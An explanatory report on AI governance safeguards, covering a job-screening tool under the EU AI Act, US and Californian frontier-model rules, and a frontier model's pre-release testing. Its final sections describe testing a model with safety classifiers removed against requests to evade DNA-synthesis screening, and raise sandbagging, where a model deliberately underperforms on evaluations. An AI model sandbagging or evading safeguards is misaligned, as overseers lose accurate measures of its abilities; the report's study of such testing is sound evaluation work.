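# Pre-deployment checks, transparency and human oversight in AI governance: what they involve and whether they reduce harm

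## What the three safeguards are and how each could prevent harm

Most plans for governing artificial intelligence (AI) rely on three safeguards, which are pre-deployment checks, transparency and human oversight. A pre-deployment check is any test or review of an AI system whose result can change whether, when or how an organisation puts it into use. Transparency means disclosing information about a system to the public, a regulator, a customer or the people it affects. Human oversight means assigning people to monitor a system in use and giving them the power to correct, override or stop it. Governments and companies apply these safeguards to systems ranging from the general-purpose models behind chatbots to small programs that score loan applications or sort medical scans. The European Union's AI Act includes requirements for all three.

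An employer's tool for screening job applicants shows how the three safeguards work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, describes a tool that assesses applicants from videos of themselves answering interview questions. One module transcribes the answers. Another, which the developer trained on 1,000 earlier applicants and their responses, scores each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100 percent, and a hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to interview in person. Poor audio is known to make the transcripts less accurate, and they are even less accurate when the applicant's first language is not English. A capable candidate with a bad microphone and a foreign accent can therefore get a low score for reasons unrelated to the job, and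 the tool causes harm if the employer then rejects that candidate.

### Pre-deployment checks

A check can spare that candidate only if testers find the fault and someone then repairs the tool or holds it back.

Testers can find only the faults their tests expose. If the developer tries the tool only on clear recordings of native speakers, it will look accurate. To expose the fault, testers need recordings of varying quality from both native and non-native speakers, and an independent judgement of the same candidates to compare with the tool's scores. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that an evaluation is valid only if its examples were absent from the training data, which is hard for outsiders to verify. A reviewer also can't replace the test by inspecting the training data. Shen and colleagues note that a representative dataset is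 neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers can correct for a skewed dataset during training, for instance by giving extra weight to examples from under-represented groups.

Finding a fault in testing prevents harm only if someone acts on it. The developer might retrain the transcription module. The employer might delay the launch, accept written answers, or bar the tool from scoring recordings below a set audio quality. These steps take time or money, and the person who runs the test may have no power to order them. It is also tempting to launch anyway and leave the hiring manager to catch the errors. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors privacy in the EU's own institutions, warns that organisations that rely on human reviewers may skimp on testing, although flawed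 algorithms often produce subtle errors that well-trained reviewers miss.

### Transparency

"Transparency" has several meanings. *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions* (2021), a study of how developers describe language software, separates disclosure from explainability. Disclosure is how much detail a system's producer gives to buyers, users or the public. Explainability is whether a person can follow how the system reached its output. Here, "transparency" means only disclosure. An on-screen explanation of one applicant's score helps the hiring manager, so it is treated as part of oversight.

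A disclosure can prevent harm only if the developer or employer makes it, it is true, it reaches someone able to act, and that person's action leads to a change in the tool or its use. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar "action cycle", based on eight American disclosure systems, including financial reporting and nutrition labels. In this cycle, users must notice the new information, consider it and act on it, and the organisation that disclosed it must then do the same with the users' response.

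If the employer publishes the tool's transcription error rates for native and non-native speakers, an applicant may never see them, or may see them but need the job too badly to apply elsewhere. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) list such failures in *Targeting Transparency*: people do not understand the information, have no real choice, or act in ways the policy's designers did not expect, and companies misread the response or ignore it. Third parties such as journalists or trade unions can partly make up for these failures by publicising the error rates and embarrassing the employer. Some managers also act before anyone reads the disclosure. Weil and colleagues cite chemical companies that cut toxic pollution once they had to report it, before the press or public reacted.

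The content of a disclosure matters as much as its existence. Shen and colleagues studied rules on disclosing the training data of AI models, and they describe a "specification gap" between a rule's purpose and what it makes companies reveal. They also describe an "enforcement gap", where nobody makes sure that companies comply and report accurately, and an "impact gap", where accurate information changes nothing. In a case of the specification gap, a developer could satisfy a duty to describe its data by truthfully publishing that it trained the hiring tool on 1,000 past applicants, without telling anyone that the tool mishears people with accents.

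Public disclosure works through people's choices, reputation and political pressure, whereas a regulator can issue orders or fines without any help from applicants. Fung and colleagues recall that American officials long collected facts about risk mainly for experts, who used them to set and enforce minimum standards, while most of the information stayed in government files. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues for publishing high-level descriptions, which can show whether fairness constraints generally apply without revealing trade secrets or helping people to game the system. Publishing the scoring formula itself would encourage applicants to tailor their applications to it. A regulator could, in principle, receive the formula and the training data in confidence and check the developer's claims against them. But Shen and colleagues observe that government agencies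 employ few people with the expertise to do this, and if the material is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the agency has checked it.

### Human oversight

The hiring manager has the last of the three chances to catch the error. She must notice that something is wrong with a score, understand what it means, have the authority to set the score aside, and do so before the rejection goes out.

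Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe the requirements more generally. An effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. They use the term "pseudo-options" for sham authority, as when a stop button does not work or a workplace routinely ignores the overseer's decisions. Control over her own actions includes attention as well as free choice, because a job can be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Intentions matter because an overseer who is able to act may have good reason not to. For example, a hiring manager whose employer rates her on speed works against her own interest when she replays doubtful recordings.

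Gaube and colleagues give the manager a warning tool that tracks audio quality and transcription errors. They note that she could still fail if she has too many applicants and too little time. When they listed who was responsible for what in the hiring case, they also found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

Even a well-equipped manager is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description of people using automated output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A manager shows this bias by hearing a fluent, well-informed answer on the video and still going by the score of 20, or by never playing the video because the score seems to settle the matter. Accepting a sound score is not automation bias. The AI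 Act uses the term a little more widely, for any tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. People can also make the opposite mistake and override correct outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much.

Gaube and colleagues' working definition of oversight is a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They define its effectiveness as "the reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms" from the system's operation. People can achieve this by taking over when the system fails, by detecting its errors, or, in the most demanding case, by relying on it so well that person and machine together outperform either alone. Sterz and colleagues focus instead on the overseer's situation. Gaube's outcome-based definition is harder to satisfy but better for judging whether oversight protects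 anybody, because a manager could have knowledge, authority and good intentions and still overturn as many sound scores as faulty ones.

### In the loop and on the loop

In the strict sense, an AI system has a "human in the loop" when no output takes effect until a person approves it. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

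The difference is clearest when the person does nothing. If the hiring manager must sign every rejection and goes on holiday, nobody is rejected, but if the tool rejects everyone who scores below 40 unless she steps in, all of those applicants are rejected. One product can combine the two arrangements, with the manager approving each invitation while rejections go out automatically. An employer could then accurately say that a human is in the loop, although nobody has to approve the rejections, which are the decisions most likely to harm applicants. Baum and Laux therefore insist that the label depends on which decision one has in mind.

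Requiring human approval does not guarantee oversight. Someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without judgement is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. Baum and Laux go further and classify oversight itself as an on-the-loop role, because the overseer stands outside the process and corrects it. They accept that one person may hold both roles, as the hiring manager does when she uses the scores for her own decisions and is also supposed to watch for bad ones. Combining the roles makes automation bias and conflicts of interest more likely. Their main remedy is to add a layer of people who are not part of the daily work. In the hiring case, these are a technician who tracks scores across groups of applicants and a compliance officer who looks into reports of unfairness.

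Timing also matters when people are on the loop. A manager who can stop a rejection before it goes out protects that applicant, while a technician who reviews the logs every Friday can only improve the tool for later applicants. Baum and Laux also recognise an anticipatory form of oversight, in which people set limits in advance, such as forbidding the tool to score any recording with too many transcription errors, and revise them with experience. They expect this form to matter most for AI systems that act too fast for anyone to follow.

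### What it means to reduce harm

Whether a safeguard reduces harm depends on what it is compared with. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes a common philosophical account of harm, in which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. By the same reasoning, a safeguard reduces harm if people fare better with it than they would have otherwise, either under the same system without the safeguard or under the practice that the system replaced.

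The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Take 1,000 suitable applicants, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that hiring managers working without the tool would wrongly reject 100 of them, the tool alone 140, and the tool with an overseer 120. Writing H for the number of wrongful rejections:

H(tool alone) − H(tool with overseer) = 140 − 120 = 20

H(old practice) − H(tool with overseer) = 100 − 120 = −20

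The overseer prevents 20 wrongful rejections, but applicants as a group are still worse off than before the employer bought the tool. A check that keeps the tool off the market leaves the old practice in place, which here prevents 40 wrongful rejections. Had the tool alone wrongly rejected only 70 people, keeping it off the market would have led to 30 more wrongful rejections. An evaluation that counts only the faults a safeguard catches will not show whether people are better off than under the old practice. *New guidance on evaluating the impact of AI interventions*, from the British civil service's Government Analysis Function, accordingly calls for comparing AI systems with the status quo.

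Nobody can observe the same applicants under both arrangements, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened under one of them. The easiest way is to compare results before and after a change. *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, a British government guide, rates this as weak evidence because other things may have changed at the same time. If complaints fall after the employer appoints an overseer, the reason may be that fewer people applied that month. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, regards a randomised trial as the most robust method for judging an AI tool. The trial assigns the tool at random, so the tool is the only expected difference between the groups. An employer could test its overseer the same way, by sending a random half of applications through review.

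A study can measure whether someone carried out the duty, whether behaviour changed, or whether harm fell, but few measure the last. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, show how much these measures can differ. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that the hiring manager has had her training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Finding out whether she catches faulty scores takes a study in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record what they detect and override. Such a study is expensive, and its result may not carry over to another workplace. It also measures only behaviour, not how many wrongful rejections the employer avoids in an ordinary week.

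Fung and colleagues make a similar distinction for disclosure. A policy has effects when it changes what people do, but it is effective only when those changes significantly advance its purpose. Nutrition labels, for example, led some dieters to buy food that was low in fat but high in calories, which changed their behaviour without making their diets much healthier.

Evidence on these safeguards ranges from what the rules require to whether harm falls. Legal texts and company documents show what duties exist, and audits of disclosures show who fulfils them. Test procedures show what a check could find, while validity studies test whether its results hold once the system is in use. Experiments on overseers measure their behaviour under controlled conditions, and field studies measure it at work, sometimes along with its effects. Case reports can trace a single harm to the step that failed,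 but cannot show how common such failures are. Theory can predict where a safeguard is likely to fail before anyone has counted the failures, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends using it, together with simulation and historical comparison, where few harms have been observed. Outcome statistics measure harm most directly but are the hardest to find. According to the OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness*, fewer than half of its member countries build benchmarks and performance indicators into their rules when they design them.

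## What laws and government programmes require

The European Union's AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is the fullest attempt to combine the three safeguards in one law. It gives most duties to the "provider", which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and some to the "deployer", which uses it. In the hiring case, the provider is the developer and the deployer is the employer. Rules for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, rely more on disclosure and, in the United States and Britain, on voluntary participation by companies.

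### The hiring tool under the EU AI Act

The Act's list of sensitive uses, Annex III, includes software that evaluates job candidates, so the hiring tool is a "high-risk system" and carries extra duties. A developer can claim an exemption for a product that does only a narrow procedural task, but not for one that profiles people, as the hiring tool does when it scores them. The tool would be illegal if it also read emotions from applicants' faces. The Act has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons, and guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, extend the ban to recruitment.

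The developer's first duty, under Article 9, is to manage risk. It must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when employers use the tool as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. It must then reduce those risks, and repeat both steps throughout the tool's life. Before selling the tool, the developer must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance. The Act does not set the thresholds, so a developer could allow three times as many transcript errors for non-native speakers as for native speakers, if it can defend its judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

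Article 10 limits that freedom a little. The test data must be sufficiently representative of the people the tool will score, and the developer must look for biases that could lead to discrimination. Comparing groups may require data such as ethnic origin, which privacy law protects closely. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets developers and employers process such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

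Before the sale, the developer must also write technical documentation covering the tool's design, data, tests and oversight arrangements. Regulators can ask for this file, but applicants never see it. The tool must log events automatically, and the developer and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Good logs would let an investigator trace a score of 20 back to a garbled transcript. The Act requires logs that help to identify risks, but it does not specify that a hiring tool must record audio quality.

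The employer learns about the tool from its instructions for use, which must give its accuracy, the known circumstances that make it risky and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups. The hiring manager may not learn about the problem with accents if the developer decides that including performance by group is not appropriate.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the developer to design the tool so that a person can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret a score, set it aside and stop the system. It does not require a person to approve each rejection, so hiring software can comply with a human on the loop. The Act does require two people to confirm identifications made by remote biometric systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd. EU data protection law separately restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, with exceptions.

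Conformity assessment is the formal check before sale that a system meets these requirements. The developer of the hiring tool does it alone, by reviewing its own documentation and quality controls, signing a declaration and entering the product in an EU database. No independent tester has to check, for example, how the tool handles a recording of an accented speaker before the developer sells it. The European Union's amending law confirms that, among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems.

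Article 26 of the Act, reprinted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the employer to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The employer remains free to organise its own staff. The article sets no maximum number of applicants per overseer and no minimum time per video.

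Article 26 also requires an employer that controls the recordings to make sure they suit the tool's purpose. Recordings from a cheap video platform with poor sound might not be suitable. The employer must monitor the tool, suspend its use if it suspects a serious risk, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. A rejected applicant can complain to a regulator and ask the employer to explain the tool's part in the decision. Private employers generally do not have to write an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, a duty that falls mainly on public bodies, lenders and insurers.

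After the sale, the developer must collect information on how the tool performs and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include death, serious damage and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, according to the Act's definition in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A pattern of discriminatory rejections could therefore count, but someone has to notice it first, and each applicant sees only their own rejection.

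Regulators can order a company to correct or withdraw a product, and they can impose fines. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online legal reference, lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for most breaches, and €7.5 million or 1 percent for supplying misleading information.

### When the high-risk rules start

None of these high-risk duties applies to the hiring tool yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

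Systems already on the market may remain exempt for much longer, because the rules will apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A single earlier sale is enough to qualify, so if the developer lawfully sells one copy of the hiring tool in November 2027, it can go on selling the same model for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but those sold to private employers have no such deadline. The exemption also gives developers a reason not to improve their systems, because rebuilding the hiring tool's transcription module to handle accents better might bring the whole tool under the Act.

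The amending law also softened a duty, in force since February 2025, for companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. Companies must now "take measures to support" that understanding, but they need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26's stricter requirement for competent overseers remains but, like the other postponed requirements, will not apply until December 2027.

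### A frontier model in Europe

The postponement did not delay the Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models. The chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The article on fines for model developers began to apply a year later.

Every developer of such a model must document how it trained and tested the model, give technical information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the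 Commission that supervises these models.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains the legal duties in more detail. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a framework defining unacceptable levels of risk, to send the AI Office a report on each new model by the time of release, and to bring in independent evaluators. It can go without the evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if it can't find anyone qualified. Signing is optional, but the legal duties apply whether or not a developer signs. According to the European Union's amending law, such codes do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the Act.

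A developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, but the Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. This chapter barely covers human oversight, which is required when someone builds the model into a high-risk system. Whoever sells that system has to design the oversight.

### California and the states that followed

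California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this broadly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and states the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require developers to use them.

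Developers also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise concerns. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for instance when a company doesn't follow its own published framework. SB 53 does not let state officials block a model's release, whatever the developer reports.

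*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Legislators risk locking in rules that do not work if they act early, and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by relying on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while officials check the claims. The report supports this approach but finds that California needs stronger capacity for evaluation and fuller incident reports, without which the state would take far more of the companies' claims on trust than it could check.

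New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators in December 2025 gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. All three states' laws concern what developers do about catastrophic risk, so they would not cover a faulty hiring tool.

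### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

The federal government chose a narrower subject. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mostly with defending computer networks. President Donald Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, two months after the AI company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. Section 3, on model testing, gave agencies 60 days for two tasks.

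The first task was to create a classified benchmark for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for making them public.

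The second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can help the government choose those partners. The 30 days run before the release to partners, although they are often described as a review before public release. The order sets no interval between the partner release and a public launch. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to an article in Lawfare, a national security law publication.

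The order expressly rules out using Section 3 to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models, and it sets no penalty for developers that do not take part. It provides only one of the three safeguards, a pre-deployment check, which covers only cyber risks. A model that passed could still pose biological risks or discriminate against job applicants.

The White House finished its AI framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026 but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose the contents, who had read them, or when companies would start to use them. Some details leaked, including an exemption for lower-cost open models, which developers let others download, described by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Stan (2026),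 in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that large companies had seen the text by September but most developers of open models had not. By then, a coalition of groups from left and right was asking the White House to publish it.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project reached an agreement with the administration in September over a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, but the White House then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

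### The dispute over licensing

Critics argue that the scheme is in effect a licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, bases this argument on events in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said it was doing so at the government's request. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Conner argues that companies can't treat a government request as optional when they have just seen the government take a rival's product off the market.

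The legal argument supports the opposite conclusion. The export controls came from a separate power, and both episodes happened before the framework existed. An article in Just Security, another law publication, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without authority from an existing statute. Companies also had their own reasons to cooperate. Lawfare reports that OpenAI promised early access within days of the signing, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

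Executive Order 14409 creates no licence in law, but the government's wishes determined when the public got GPT-5.6, which is the practical effect of a licence. Two episodes within a month don't prove that a permanent system exists. The stronger complaint is about secrecy, since an ordinary licensing law would at least give applicants published criteria and a way to appeal. Conner warns that without them a president could favour political allies or a company in which his family had invested. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because the rules are unpublished.

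### Testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

Federal testing of frontier models predates the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under agreements with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. They allow the government to evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure capabilities the safeguards might hide.

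CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that were still unreleased, so companies do cooperate. But the announcement does not state how many evaluations found a serious problem, or whether any developer delayed a launch as a result. It refers to "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides whether to make them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

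Britain's position is similar for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers and has no legal power to block a release. Ordinary systems such as the hiring tool come under general laws on discrimination and data protection. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found these laws "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. The committee also objected that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often worse placed to find the faults. It called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses, but its recommendations to the government are not binding.

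The table compares the schemes as they stand on paper.

| Scheme | Who tests | Who sees the result | Who can stop release | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, hiring tool (from 2 December 2027) | The developer | Regulators on request; the employer gets accuracy figures | The developer; regulators can order withdrawal after sale | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
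| EU AI Act, frontier model with systemic risk | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the code | The AI Office | The developer; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The public, in summary; a state office for internal use | The developer | Penalties up to $1 million per violation |
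| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | The agencies; the developer "as appropriate" | The developer, under the order itself | The order sets no penalty |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI and other federal evaluators | The government and the developer | The developer | NIST has announced no penalty |
| Britain, frontier model | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | The institute and the developer; the public in part | The developer | No specific penalty |

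In every row, the developer first decides whether to release the system. The European rows differ because a regulator can overrule that decision afterwards, which protects later users but not people the system has already harmed.

### Should independent testing be mandatory?

One argument for compulsory testing is that companies can opt out of voluntary schemes. The Congressional Research Service warns that such schemes leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Careless developers are the least likely to volunteer because they have the most to lose from a test. Five leading American companies have signed agreements with CAISI or its parent agency, which weakens this concern for now. But any of them could withdraw if a test threatened an important launch.

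Independence matters too, because a developer that tests its own product profits from a good result. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outside assessors could reduce this conflict of interest and bring expertise that the developer lacks. Government testers may not be neutral either. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director helps to set the standard and then judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch the agency's errors, and proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers, but they depend on the government,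 which would make the final decision.

Defenders of voluntary schemes can argue that the tests are not yet good enough to be written into law. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which sees value in outside assessment, says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Experts also disagree about which risks matter most. A law that required models to pass today's tests could block safe models and officially approve dangerous ones. Voluntary testers can also change their methods in weeks, while legislators may need years to amend a law.

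Europe's experience also supports the concern that capacity may be too limited. The EU's law was binding and set a fixed date, but the EU still had to delay the duties for hiring tools by 16 months because the necessary standards and institutions were missing. Most of those duties did not require outside assessors. A law requiring independent tests of every high-risk system would need many more qualified testers than one covering only a handful of frontier models.

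The objections politicians hear most are about speed and competition. According to Lawfare, the most prominent complaint about the draft order was that it would slow American developers in the race with China. A 30-day review is a significant delay when companies release new models every few months. That argument is much weaker for hiring software, where a month's delay threatens no national interest and employers can still hire the old way.

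The Congressional Research Service cites two proposals in Congress. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require certain systems to be evaluated before deployment, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2026 discussion draft, would cover security testing of frontier models. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

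On balance, the arguments favour compulsory access for outside assessors to the most capable models, along with a duty to report what they find. Both measures would be useful even with imperfect tests, and would stop developers from avoiding scrutiny by refusing access. The case for a fixed pass mark is weaker while the tests remain unreliable. But access and reporting alone would let a developer ignore a bad result, so somebody needs the power to delay release in serious cases, under published rules and with a right of appeal. For ordinary high-risk systems, requiring outside tests makes most sense where the harm would be grave or where victims would struggle to detect it, as when a hiring tool wrongly rejects them.

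### Legal texts as evidence

The fact that a law imposes a duty does not show that anyone performs it. SB 53, for example, requires a published risk report, but the report may omit the most worrying test.

The wording of a law also doesn't show what companies would have done without it. Developers were already testing frontier models before SB 53 and the code of practice, so a test done today is not necessarily a result of either. The duties in the AI Act's high-risk chapter have not started, so there is no record to examine yet. Outsiders can't read the framework under Executive Order 14409, so they can't tell what a participating company has agreed to do.

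## How a frontier model is tested before release

The laws on frontier models leave developers to design and run most of the tests themselves. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 is a useful example because both the company and an outside tester published accounts of the testing. Other companies follow similar steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists features they share, including a timetable for tests, a commitment to measure a model's full abilities, and conditions for halting development.

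### Choosing the risks and the thresholds

A developer first decides which dangers to look for. OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up the development of AI itself. Other companies have different lists. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a nonprofit grades AI companies on safety, notes that Google DeepMind has added manipulation and misalignment (behaviour a model's developers did not intend) to its list. The law also influences these choices. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

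The company then decides what level of ability requires safeguards. Under its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold in any category until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. For a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

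A model that reaches either threshold can still be released. OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.2 Astra in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and known risks at release. According to the passage quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and the High threshold in the other two categories, and released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

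OpenAI itself judges whether those safeguards reduce the risk enough. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to make its thresholds measurable and enforceable by outsiders, and to notify the authorities when a model crosses one. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

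### Testing what the model can do

Capability tests measure how much a model could help someone who wanted to misuse it. Testers write tasks that resemble parts of making a weapon, for example, because they can't ask a model for a weapon and check whether it works.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests that the biosecurity organisation ran before the model's public release. In one, the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio put difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses to each version of the model at least ten times. The first version it received scored about 61 percent, roughly three points more than the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Human experts averaged 21.6 percent. Exceeding the expert average doesn't by itself place a model at the High threshold for biology, which OpenAI assesses with several tests. GPT-6.2 Astra can answer questions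 that most experts get wrong, but the test doesn't establish whether a beginner could grow a virus with its help, which would also take materials, equipment and practical skill.

A model scores nothing on questions it refuses to answer, so testers try to draw out its full ability, which is called elicitation. OpenAI advised SecureBio on how to get the best performance from Astra and supplied a "railfree" version without biological safeguards. SecureBio also left refused questions out of its scores on the knowledge tests. In a longer task, the railfree model had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers, and it scored between 77.9 and 106.6 percent of the published results.

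Elicitation can still fail if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on OpenAI's biology tests for the High threshold. Mowshowitz wondered whether sandbagging might have contributed, but this was a general worry, and he had no evidence for it.

### Testing whether the safeguards hold

GPT-6.2 Astra has two main layers of protection against biological misuse. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and also runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Testers have to switch off one layer to find out whether the other works.

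SecureBio tested Astra with and without its classifiers by asking it to help someone evade the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. With all its safeguards on, Astra refused every request. With the classifiers off, the first version refused only 2.1 percent, although earlier models had refused 100 percent under the same conditions. If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, the classifiers would have hidden this fault. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

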